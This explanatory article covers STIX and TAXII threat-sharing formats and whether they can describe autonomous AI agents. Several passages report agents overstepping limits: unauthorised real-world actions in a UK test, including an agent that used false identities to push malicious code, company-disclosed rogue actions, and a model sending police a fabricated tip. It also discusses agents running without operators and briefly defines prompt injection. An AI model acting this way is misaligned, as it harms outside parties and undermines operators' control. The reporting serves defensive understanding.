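# Machine-readable threat indicator standards and autonomous AI agents

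## Threat sharing and autonomous agents: the basic terms

Threat indicator standards are shared formats that organisations use to describe attacks on computer systems, so that other organisations' software can read the descriptions and act on them. The best known are STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a web protocol for delivering the descriptions. Both date from a time when attackers were people using malicious software that did what its author wrote. During 2026, AI developers and government testers disclosed dozens of incidents in which an AI system itself chose and carried out unauthorised actions. It is an open question whether the existing formats can describe such a system well enough for another organisation to recognise it on its own network.

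### One exchange, from discovery to block

Suppose a bank's security team notices a workstation sending data every night to the internet address 203.0.113.40. The address is an *observable*, a fact seen on a system or network. A file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and a cryptocurrency wallet's address are also observables. Calling something an observable does not imply that it is malicious, since many workstations send data at night for routine reasons.

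The team examines the machine, finds the program making the connections, and concludes that someone is using the server at that address to control infected computers. It can now write an *indicator*, which is a pattern over observables with a stated meaning and period of validity. Here the pattern is any outbound connection to 203.0.113.40, and it means that the machine making the connection probably carries this malware. The indicator might expire after three months, because attackers abandon addresses and the hosting company then rents them to innocent customers.

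The bank publishes the indicator on a *feed*, a stream of such records that subscribers' machines collect on a schedule. A few minutes later, a hospital's firewall picks it up and starts blocking connections to the address, without anyone at the hospital reading it. This is one of the simplest uses of threat information. A draft security profile from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists knowledge of adversaries' current addresses as a way to block traffic in both directions. If a hospital laptop then tries to reach the server, the hospital can let the bank know it was not the only target by sending back a *sighting*, a record that someone saw a given indicator or threat, with times and a count.

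An attacker can rent a new address in minutes, so defenders also share descriptions of how the attacker works. These descriptions cover *tactics, techniques and procedures* (TTPs), which are the attacker's goals, its general methods, and the specific way it carries them out. In the bank's case, the goal might be to get a foothold in the network, the method a deceptive email, and the procedure a false invoice whose attached spreadsheet downloads the program. The attacker may well keep using the invoice trick after changing addresses a dozen times, but a firewall cannot block a false invoice the way it blocks an address.

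Defenders shared all of this before there were standards, mostly as emails and PDF reports. Someone at each receiving organisation had to read the report, pick out the addresses and hashes, and enter them into the local equipment. Many authors deliberately misspelled web addresses to prevent accidental clicks, so someone then had to correct them. Reports seldom gave an expiry date, and readers had no standard way to reply that they had seen the same thing. The work grew with the number of reports multiplied by the number of recipients, and the addresses went out of date while people did it.

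Inconsistent wording also caused trouble. If one report uses "Energy" and another uses "Energy Sector", a reader can tell that they mean the same industry, but a computer comparing the text will find two different strings. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025), a corrected draft of the current specification, gives this example and supplies lists of suggested terms for this reason.

### From MITRE to OASIS, and from XML to JSON

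MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, developed STIX and TAXII in the early 2010s with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. In 2015 the department transferred both to OASIS, an industry consortium that maintains open technical standards, and a committee of vendors, government bodies and response teams has managed them since. The department and MITRE were still involved in the 2025 draft, when one of the committee's two chairs was from Homeland Security and one of the four editors was from MITRE.

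The first generation of STIX used XML, a markup language that wraps each piece of data in named tags. It was expressive but heavy, and producers could often record the same fact in several valid ways, so receiving software had to handle all of them. STIX 2.0, published in 2017, was a redesign in JSON, the lighter notation that most web services use. OASIS approved version 2.1 as a standard in 2021. Tools that conform to 2.1 must support JSON and may also support other encodings. The OASIS committee also looked at existing languages for writing detection patterns, including Snort (for network traffic) and YARA (for files). It wrote its own because, by OASIS's account, none of them covered what STIX needed.

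Version 2.1 also made a change that matters for unfamiliar kinds of threat. In 2.0 an observable could exist only inside a larger record of an observation, but in 2.1 it can stand alone, and anyone can link it to other things later. According to OASIS, these observable records hold facts about what happened on a network or host, but not who did it, when or why. Analysts supply that information through separate, higher-level objects. Version 2.1 defines eighteen kinds of these, including malware, tool and threat actor, but none for an AI agent or AI model. Users can define extensions, so STIX may still be able to describe one.

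### Agent, model, harness, instance

An *autonomous agent* is an AI model run in software that lets it choose and carry out many actions without anyone approving each one. The *model* is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies tools (such as a web browser or a command line), memory and instructions. An *agent instance* is one running copy of the model and harness together. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits.

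These distinctions determine what a shared record would identify. Two criminals can run the same model in different harnesses, and one criminal can change the model overnight and keep the harness. An agent can also use a model through a provider's online service, in which case the model's weights are not on the computer that attacks the victim. Blocking an address may stop one instance and leave many others running elsewhere.

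The clearest official definition of agents is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST issued on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act there on their own to pursue a goal that someone has set. They typically combine at least one generative model with "scaffolding software" (another name for the harness), and a single system may contain several sub-agents plus software to coordinate them.

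The agencies call these systems "SI agents". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that surpasses human intellect in every domain, but the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, uses SI for the technologies that the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence already covers. An "SI agent" in an American government document is therefore an AI agent, whatever its level of ability.

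The order doesn't change statutes, and according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, agencies need not revise older regulations or contracts either. Both terms will therefore remain in use for some time. This is a nuisance for human readers, but it repeats the "Energy Sector" problem for software that matches strings, and a shared format for agents would have to settle on one term.

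### Three situations a record might have to describe

The most familiar case is a human attacker using an agent to do some or most of the work of breaking into a network, perhaps with an agentic offensive framework such as ARTEX, a harness built to automate intrusion. An attacker can also use another party's agent through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. In both cases a person is using the agent for a purpose, so much of what STIX already records about threat actors and their tools should still apply.

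An agent can also exceed its instructions and produce what looks like a hostile campaign with no attacker involved. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The rate is a poor guide to the behaviour of commercial products because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

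This was not confined to one laboratory's test. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected outside parties, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. The author, an executive at a security firm, puts the true number at over 80 by his own tally, a figure that deserves more caution than the count of disclosures.

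The remaining possibility is an agent that sustains itself without an operator. It pays for its own computing, maintains its own access to a model, and keeps running even though nobody directs it or has committed to switching it off.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The three agencies coined the term *SI control incident* for an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" which the operator imposed to keep the agents within their task or under human supervision. An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to take it. An *SI control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

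The phrase "any adversarial source" covers prompt injections and hidden triggers. If an agent deletes a database because a stranger's prompt injection told it to, or because someone had built a hidden trigger into the model, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed. Both cases therefore belong with human attacks. National Law Review puts the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. TechRadar considers excluding such cases a blind spot, because an organisation that suffers the damage needs help whatever the cause. That is a fair complaint about the guidance's coverage, but the exclusion seems right as a way of classifying incidents. Investigators would look for a person behind an injected agent, but for failures in the training, harness or limits of an uninstructed one.

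A control incident need not cause harm, since it "may or may not affect an external party". The agent's pestering of the open-source maintainer would therefore probably count as a full incident, even though it failed, provided the action was significant and outside the scope the testers had set. A near-miss would be earlier in the sequence of events, such as the discovery that an agent could have reached the open internet through a gap in its test environment but had not yet done so.

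The agencies compare their term with the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is broadly an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security law or policy. The system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers unasked. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it was told to leave alone may cause a control incident without breaking into anything. The definitions also differ on timing. The cybersecurity definition covers events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, whereas an imminent control failure is only a near-miss, so the same close call could be an incident under one definition and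 a near-miss under the other.

NIST seems likely to treat cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems separately from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a revision of its main incident-response guide with one part for the cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for the rest.

Victims would find it hard to label activity "uninstructed" in a shared record because the word describes a cause, and they see only the effects. A firewall log contains the same address and requests whether a criminal, a poisoned web page or nobody instructed the agent. Usually only the operator, which has the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, can tell these cases apart, and it may be slow to report what it knows. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. STIX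 suits this situation fairly well because it stores observed facts separately from judgements about who acted and why. A victim could publish the observables at once, and the operator could add the explanation when it has one.

### Whether any agent runs without an operator

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed example of an agent that sustains itself without an operator. The incidents that the four companies disclosed do not qualify because they arose in training or evaluation run by an identifiable organisation. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, but this does not qualify either, because the model had an operator throughout.

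The absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it seems, because confirming one would require showing that no person holds the passwords or secretly pays the bills. A criminal would also have good reason to pass off an agent as ownerless. NIST, NSA and CISA already treat some of what would make such an agent possible as worth guarding against, and they tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

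An agent on its own would also need a machine to run on, a way to pay for it, a harness, and either a copy of the weights or a working key to a model service. Any of these could leave an observable, but none would by itself prove that the agent had no operator.

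## How STIX encodes a threat and TAXII delivers it

STIX describes a threat as a set of small JSON records, called *objects*, that refer to one another by identifier. The bank's warning about 203.0.113.40 and the hospital's reply together take eight objects. That is a lot for one bad address, but separate objects let each organisation add what it knows without editing anyone else's records, and let a firewall use only the object it needs.

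### Domain objects, observables and relationships

*Domain objects* hold what analysts have concluded. They include indicators, malware, infrastructure (the servers and services an attack relies on), attack patterns (methods, such as deceptive emails) and threat actors. An intrusion set groups activity that seems to come from one organisation, so analysts can use it before they know which one it is.

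Besides the eighteen working types, version 2.1 has an incident type that OASIS describes as a stub. It has a name, a description and the properties common to all domain objects, but no relationships of its own. The stub is a poor fit for the control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA defined. A sender who wanted to record that nobody had instructed the agent would have to use an extension or write it in the free-text description, where software can't rely on finding it.

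*Cyber-observable objects* hold the facts. There happen to be eighteen types of these too:

| Subject | Observable types |
|---|---|
| Networks | IPv4 address, IPv6 address, MAC address, domain name, URL, network traffic, autonomous system |
| Files and programs | file, directory, artifact (raw data, such as a file's contents), software, process, mutex (a lock that running programs use to coordinate), Windows registry key |
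| Email | email address, email message |
| Accounts and certificates | user account, X.509 certificate |

"Autonomous system" is an old networking term for a group of internet addresses under one routing policy, and is unrelated to autonomous agents.

None of the eighteen types represents a cryptocurrency wallet, an API key (a password that software uses to reach an online service), an AI model, a harness, a prompt or an agent instance. A file object can still record the hash of a model weights file, a software object can name a harness, and a process object can record that the harness was running. But nothing in these objects identifies the weights, harness or process as part of an agent, so another organisation's software would treat the harness like any other program.

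*Relationship objects* connect the others. The general-purpose type holds a source, a target and a term for the link between them, such as `indicates` or `uses`. The sighting is a separate type because it needs extra properties, such as a count. Some links are instead built into an object as properties, such as `created_by_ref`, which can name an indicator's creator. Only an object's creator can make a built-in link, but anyone can publish a relationship between two objects that other people wrote. If a university discovers that the bank's malware also uses a second server, it can publish that link without involving the bank and state its own level of confidence.

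### Identifiers that match without coordination

Every object has an identifier made of its type, two hyphens and a UUID, which is a 128-bit number written in hexadecimal. Domain and relationship objects normally get random UUIDs. If the bank and the hospital each write a malware object for the same program, the two objects have different identifiers and aren't marked as duplicates until someone publishes a `duplicate-of` relationship between them. This is reasonable because two analysts may disagree about what the program is.

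There is much less to disagree about in a record of the address 198.51.100.3. OASIS therefore recommends that producers compute an observable's identifier from its contents, as follows:

1. Take the *ID contributing properties*, which the specification lists for each type of observable. An IPv4 address has just one, its value.
2. Write them as JSON in a standard form that fixes the spacing and order, which here gives `{"value":"198.51.100.3"}`.
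3. Combine that text with a fixed namespace (a UUID that OASIS chose for this purpose), hash the result, and format it as a version 5 UUID.

The result is `ipv4-addr--28bb3599-77cd-5a82-a950-b5bc3caf07c4`. The same identifier appears in two unrelated examples in the specification because both involve that address. Any producer that follows these steps will independently get the same identifier, so a receiver can merge different producers' records of the address by comparing identifiers.

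This only works if the input text is exactly the same. STIX allows a producer to write a single IPv4 address with or without the suffix `/32`, and the two spellings give unrelated identifiers.

A bad choice of contributing properties does more damage, because including an incidental property gives the same thing several identifiers. The file object arguably has this problem, because its contributing properties include the file's name as well as its hashes. The bank's `invoice.exe` and the hospital's `update.exe` get different identifiers even if their contents are identical.

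Leaving out something essential is worse, because different things then get the same identifier. If a new observable for agents had an identifier computed from the model's name alone, every agent running that model would share it, and a receiver might merge a criminal's agent with a hospital's scheduling assistant. The two would be hard to separate afterwards, because observables normally have no version history or creator property.

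Some objects may have no suitable contributing properties. STIX defines none for process objects, which get random UUIDs because a process number means little outside the machine and moment it came from. An agent instance could pose the same problem.

Computed identifiers can also reveal the data they were computed from. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so anyone can compute the identifier for each one and match a given identifier to its address. This works even if the sender deletes the address from the record but keeps the identifier.

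### Updating, withdrawing and expiring a record

When the bank corrects its indicator, it republishes the object under the same identifier with a later `modified` time. Receivers treat the copy with the latest time as current, even if copies arrive out of order. Only the creator may publish a new version. If the hospital wants to change the bank's indicator, it must create a new one, preferably with a `derived-from` relationship to the original. But the common properties in OASIS's specification do not include a digital signature, so the hospital cannot tell from the object alone whether an update really came from the bank, and has to trust whoever supplied it.

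To withdraw an indicator, the bank publishes a version with `revoked` set to true. This permanently withdraws all earlier versions too, so the bank can't reinstate the indicator later and can only create a new one. The OASIS specification lets receivers decide how to handle revoked objects, though most would presumably stop blocking the address.

Every indicator must have a `valid_from` time. The `valid_until` time is optional, and an indicator without one never expires. That is fine for a file hash, which will still identify the same file in ten years, but it's a bad default for an internet address.

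### Confidence and handling instructions

The optional `confidence` property is a whole number from 0 to 100 that shows how sure the creator is that the object is correct. The specification has fixed tables for converting this number to other scales. If the property is missing, a receiver should treat the creator's confidence as unknown rather than low or high.

Observables have no confidence property, so the bank should record its doubts as a confidence value on the indicator, or on the relationship that connects the address to the malware. A victim who suspected an agent could likewise set a confidence of 40 on the relationship that attributes the intrusion to the agent.

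*Data markings* tell the recipient how it may use or share an object. The usual ones come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. STIX 2.1 has four built-in TLP markings. Red information is for the named recipients only. Recipients can share amber information within their own organisation and with clients who need it, green information within their community, and white information with anyone.

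In 2022 FIRST released version 2.0 of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which renamed the "white" label to "clear" and added a stricter version of "amber" that does not allow sharing with clients. STIX 2.1 was already a standard by then, and OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) gives TLP 2.0 as an example of an outside framework that needs an extension.

A marking can cover a whole object or only parts of it. In one OASIS example, an indicator has a green name, an amber description and a red pattern. Markings depend on the recipient's cooperation because they don't encrypt anything. They also depend on the recipient's software, because STIX requires support for versions but not for markings.

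### Reading a pattern

The simplest version of the bank's indicator matches any connection to one address. A more selective pattern could look for the malware file and then the connection (with the hash shortened here):

```
([file:hashes.'SHA-256' = 'a41f...09c2']
  FOLLOWEDBY
 [network-traffic:dst_ref.value = '203.0.113.40'
  AND network-traffic:dst_port = 443])
WITHIN 3600 SECONDS
```

The smallest unit of a STIX pattern is a comparison between a property and a value. The part before the colon is a type of observable, and the part after it is a path to one of that type's properties. The path `dst_ref.value` leads from the traffic record to the address stored in a separate object for the destination.

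Each pair of square brackets must match a single observation, a record of something seen at a particular time. The `AND` inside the second pair therefore requires one connection with both the right address and the right port. An `AND` between two pairs of brackets would require two separate observations, in either order. `FOLLOWEDBY` also requires two, but the second can't be earlier than the first.

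`WITHIN 3600 SECONDS` requires both observations to fall within an hour of each other. Without the round brackets, the time window would apply only to the network connection, and it has no effect on a single observation. Of the two other qualifiers, `REPEATS 5 TIMES` requires five matching observations, and `START ... STOP ...` restricts a match to the period between two dates.

If the receiver's software pools data from a whole network, this pattern could match when the file is on one machine and the connection comes from another, because it doesn't require both to be on the same computer.

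Many products can't evaluate such a pattern. A simple firewall inspects connections but not files, and may not keep a record of what happened an hour ago. OASIS therefore defines three levels of support: basic, basic plus the operators that join observations, and full. A bank that wanted every subscriber to be able to use the indicator would publish the one-line version as well. It could also publish a pattern in Snort or YARA if it set the indicator's `pattern_type` to match. However, the STIX language is the only one that every conforming product must support.

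Patterns can only test properties that observables have, so the lack of an observable type for wallets or models limits what an indicator can detect as well as what a record can describe.

### The bank's warning as a bundle

A *bundle* is a container for any collection of STIX objects. The one below holds what the bank and the hospital have published. It uses short identifiers instead of UUIDs and omits the version numbers and creation times that real objects need.

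```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--1",
  "objects": [
    { "type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--1",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--bank",
      "name": "Traffic to InvoiceRAT control server",
      "pattern": "[network-traffic:dst_ref.value = '203.0.113.40']",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-10-05T00:00:00Z",
      "valid_until": "2027-01-05T00:00:00Z",
      "confidence": 85 },

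    { "type": "malware", "id": "malware--1",
      "name": "InvoiceRAT", "is_family": true,
      "malware_types": ["remote-access-trojan"] },

    { "type": "infrastructure", "id": "infrastructure--1",
      "name": "InvoiceRAT control server",
      "infrastructure_types": ["command-and-control"] },

    { "type": "ipv4-addr", "id": "ipv4-addr--1",
      "value": "203.0.113.40" },

    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--1",
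      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--1", "target_ref": "malware--1" },

    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--2",
      "relationship_type": "beacons-to",
      "source_ref": "malware--1", "target_ref": "infrastructure--1" },

    { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--3",
      "relationship_type": "consists-of",
      "source_ref": "infrastructure--1", "target_ref": "ipv4-addr--1" },

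    { "type": "sighting", "id": "sighting--1",
      "created_by_ref": "identity--hospital",
      "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--1", "count": 3,
      "first_seen": "2026-10-05T09:12:00Z",
      "last_seen": "2026-10-05T11:40:00Z" }
  ]
}
```

According to these objects, traffic to the address indicates malware called InvoiceRAT, which contacts a control server there, and the hospital saw matching traffic three times in one morning. If the attacker adds a second server, the bank can publish another address object and another `consists-of` relationship without changing the malware or infrastructure objects.

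The address appears twice. In the indicator's pattern, it is text for detection software to match, and in the `ipv4-addr` object, it is a fact that analysts can link to other objects. STIX does not connect the two automatically, so someone who searches for the address object by its identifier won't find the indicator unless they follow the relationships between them.

The bundle doesn't include the identity objects for the bank and the hospital. STIX permits this because a reference can point to an object that the receiver doesn't have. Putting objects in the same bundle doesn't imply that they are related, so without the three relationships, a receiver would have no grounds to link the malware to the server.

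### From the bank's server to the hospital's firewall

A bundle is convenient for sending STIX by email or as a file. For transfers between servers and clients, OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) replaced it with a simpler wrapper, the *envelope*, which holds a list of objects and indicates whether there are more to come. All traffic goes over HTTPS.

The bank first sends its objects to a *collection*, a store of objects on a TAXII server. The server may need time to process them, so it returns a status record that the bank can check later. This record counts the objects that the server has accepted, rejected or not yet processed. One submission can include all three, so the bank should check the record. If the server rejected the malware object but accepted the relationships, the relationships would refer to an object missing from the collection.

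The hospital's software, the client, starts at the server's discovery address, which ends in `/taxii2/`. There it finds a list of *API roots*. An API root is a base address that often serves one group of organisations that trust each other, and it can have its own access rules. Each one can contain several collections. After choosing a collection, the client might send this request (with the collection's identifier shortened):

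```
GET /health-finance/collections/91a7.../objects/
    ?added_after=2026-10-05T08:00:00.000000Z
    &match[type]=indicator,malware
    &limit=100
```

The `added_after` time refers to when the server added an object to the collection, not to the dates inside the object. If the bank wrote an indicator in August and uploaded it in October, the hospital would still receive it as new.

The `match` filter selects objects by type, identifier, version or STIX version. An object needs to match only one of the comma-separated values within a filter, but it must satisfy every filter in the request. The request above would return the indicator and the malware but none of the relationships, so the hospital could block the address but would not learn which malware it belonged to.

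OASIS defines no filter for an object's contents, such as an address. The hospital can partly work around this by computing the identifier for 203.0.113.40 and requesting that object. It would get the address object if the collection has one, but it would miss any indicator that mentions the address only in its pattern.

TAXII servers send large collections in pages. In OASIS's example, a collection holds 1,000 records and the server sends 100 at a time, so the client needs ten requests. Each envelope except the last has `more` set to true and may include a `next` token for the client to send back with its next request. Page limits vary between servers. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, cut its maximum from 5,000 objects to 1,000 in May 2025 to reduce the load on its server. At that limit, fetching a million objects would take at least a thousand requests.

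If the server doesn't supply a token, the client can ask for objects added after the last one it received. While the committee was drafting this method in 2019, a participant on OASIS's mailing list asked what would happen if more than 100 records had been added at the same time. The client would miss any records that had the same timestamp as the last one but didn't fit on the page. The published standard has microsecond timestamps and the optional token, so the problem should be rare, but it could still occur if a server gives a whole batch one timestamp and provides no token.

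Once the client has everything, it stores the time of the last addition and uses it in its next request, perhaps ten minutes later. This is called *polling*, and the delay in spreading a warning depends partly on how often subscribers poll. A hospital that polls hourly could be up to an hour late in blocking the address, which may matter more as attacks become faster. OASIS also planned *channels*, through which a server would push new objects to subscribers at once, but version 2.1 only reserves the names for them.

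Polling can also cause the hospital to miss a revocation. By default the server returns only the latest version of each object, so if the bank revokes its indicator, the hospital should receive the revoked version the next time it polls. However, OASIS sets no minimum time for a server to keep an object. If the server deletes the revoked indicator before the hospital polls, the hospital will never learn of the revocation and will probably keep blocking the address until the indicator expires. The hospital also can't assume that a missing object was revoked, because servers delete objects to save space and may leave out objects that a client has no permission to see.

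### Extensions, and receivers that don't know them

Small additions to STIX do not need an extension. Its lists of suggested terms are not binding, so a producer could set a threat actor's type to `autonomous-agent` today. Producers can also invent relationship names. But receivers may ignore terms they don't recognise, and the "Energy Sector" problem occurs again.

For anything more structured, a producer publishes an *extension definition*. This is a STIX object with a name, a version number and a schema, which is a formal description of the new content. An extension can do three things:

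- It can create a new type of object, whether a domain object, an observable or a relationship. The new type must have the usual common properties, and the author of a new observable should also decide which properties contribute to its identifier.
- It can add properties to an existing type in a nested block, under the extension's own identifier.
- It can add properties at the top level of an existing type, alongside the standard ones.

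OASIS prefers nesting for added properties. If two companies both add a top-level property called `model`, one meaning an AI model and the other a laptop's model number, a receiver has no standard way to tell them apart. Nested properties avoid this because each block has a unique label. New object types can clash in the same way as top-level properties, since two organisations could each publish a different type called `ai-agent`. An extension can't redefine anything already in the standard, and if a later version of STIX gives another meaning to a name the extension uses, the later version prevails.

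A nested addition to the bank's indicator might look like this:

```json
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--7": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "requests_per_minute": 340
  }
}
```

OASIS permits a receiver that does not know extension 7 to ignore the extension and process the rest of the indicator, or to refuse the content. If the receiver ignores the extension, the hospital still gets a working pattern and blocks the address, losing only the detail about speed, but if it refuses the content, the hospital may get nothing.

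The same two options have a harsher effect on new object types. If the bank sends an `ai-agent` object to a hospital that doesn't recognize the type, even a tolerant receiver can do little more than store it, and any relationship to the agent points to something the hospital can't interpret. An agent extension would therefore be safest if it added only explanation and left everything a receiver needs in order to act, such as addresses, file hashes and patterns, in standard objects.

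The receiver may be able to look up an extension it doesn't know, because the definition includes the schema or a link to it. OASIS suggests that software that checks STIX for errors look for the extension in its own files, on known TAXII servers and in public repositories. It also expects such software to accept unknown extensions by default. This stops valid records from failing the check, but software without the schema can't catch mistakes inside the extension.

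OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0*, a draft from October 2021, sets out what security products must do to claim that they can exchange STIX with one another. Its 21 areas include indicators, sightings, confidence, data markings and versioning, but not extensions or incidents. A firewall could apparently pass every test that applies to it even if its maker had never tried it with an unknown extension.

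### Whether a newer version covers agents

OASIS's committee page still listed STIX 2.1 and TAXII 2.1 as the latest standards in April 2026. A corrected draft of STIX 2.1 went through a short public review that ended on 7 May 2025 (OASIS, 2025). The draft mostly fixes errors and adds a few terms, including "rust" as a programming language, "legal" as an industry and "private-sector" as a type of threat actor. It adds no object for agents or models.

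It is harder to tell whether anyone has written an extension for AI agents. OASIS keeps a public repository of extension definitions, with links to some hosted elsewhere, but does not require authors to list theirs. A group of companies could already be using an unpublished extension for agents among themselves.

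## How well shared indicators have worked

The usual argument for common formats is that they make threat sharing scalable, which is true of sending and reading indicators. A bank can publish a million indicators with little more effort than one, and any number of firewalls can read them. According to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, companies and other bodies outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat data until a 2015 law led to automated tools.

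The hospital benefits only if its feed includes the server that attacks it (coverage), the warning arrives before the attack (timeliness), and someone or something at the hospital acts on it (use). A feed can contain an enormous number of indicators and still fail all three conditions. Sharing programmes announce totals for volume, which is by far the easiest of the four to measure.

### What the feeds catch, and when

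*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes, both free and commercial. It measured how large each feed was, how much of its content appeared nowhere else, and how quickly it listed a threat compared with the others. It also checked the feeds against outside evidence, including data from a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses where most of the traffic comes from machines scanning the internet for targets. Even pooled, the feeds missed most of the scanners that the telescope recorded. The feeds had little in common, and the larger ones weren't reliably better.

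*A different cup of TI* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators of two leading vendors of paid threat intelligence with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 threat actors that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the slower vendor listed it a month later on average.

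Low overlap between vendors' lists suggests low coverage. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for one actor, and 30 are on both lists. If the lists were independent samples of everything the actor uses, the first vendor would hold about 3% of the total, because it holds 3% of the second vendor's sample. The total would be about 33,000 indicators (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30), and the two lists together would cover about 6% of it. Real lists aren't independent, because vendors serve different customers, which reduces overlap and makes coverage look worse than it is, but also read the same public reports, which increases overlap and makes coverage look better. The calculation therefore illustrates the problem only roughly and doesn't estimate either vendor's coverage.

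Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that they were relatively unconcerned about poor coverage and small volume. They mainly wanted to save their analysts' time, and they judged vendors informally instead of measuring detection. A well-explained report on one relevant attacker may be more useful to such a team than 10,000 unexplained addresses. Customers who never measure coverage may also not know how much their vendors miss.

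Neither study was specifically about STIX. The best evidence on STIX is *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which is based on about 6 million STIX objects that ten public sources released between October 2014 and April 2023. Sharing grew over the period, but the researchers considered the volume low relative to the number of threats. Timeliness depended on the type of data. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in STIX no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and links against many security products. Malware signatures were much slower to appear in STIX.

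Producers also used very little of what the format offers. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of the indicator objects supplied a security rule for detecting an attack, and 19% of the threat actor objects contained incorrect information. The bank's bundle, with its malware, infrastructure and relationships, therefore shows what STIX can do rather than how people usually use it. Producers could easily leave most fields of a new object type for AI agents empty too, even if its schema were detailed.

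The sample leaves out members-only feeds. Those feeds may contain better material, although the commercial comparison gives some reason to doubt it.

In 2020 volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which grew to more than 4,000 members and published a free list of malicious domains. *Helping hands* (2022), by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, found that the coalition mostly repackaged what the security industry already had. Abuse-detection services had already identified 58.4% of the domains on the overall list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The coalition added most where the threat was new and existing services had not caught up, which is roughly the situation with AI agents now.

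COVID-19 domains made up only a few per cent of the coalition's list. The coalition accepted a domain only if enough products on VirusTotal had already flagged it, which kept false alarms down but excluded many of its members' own discoveries. Anyone sharing records of a new kind of threat would face the same trade-off, because a check against existing detection systems rejects threats those systems don't yet detect.

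### Automated Indicator Sharing, 2016 to 2024

The US government has run the best-documented test of machine-to-machine sharing. CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 as a free service for exchanging unclassified indicators in real time. Participants send indicators to CISA, which screens them for personal information, removes the sender's identity and passes them on. CISA keeps separate collections for federal agencies, for all participants, and for companies that have signed a further agreement.

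The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The last column also includes defensive measures, such as detection rules.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | not given |
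| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

By 2024, the volume of sharing through AIS had almost recovered, but the number of participants was about the same as in its first year. The volume figures are also less reliable than they appear. CISA reported that sharing rose by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020 but could not validate that number, according to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022).

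Individual participants account for most of the swings since then. One federal partner had been supplying about 9 million indicators, and when it stopped in 2022, the federal collection shrank by 99%. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes the partner's departure to security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and passes on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million indicators.

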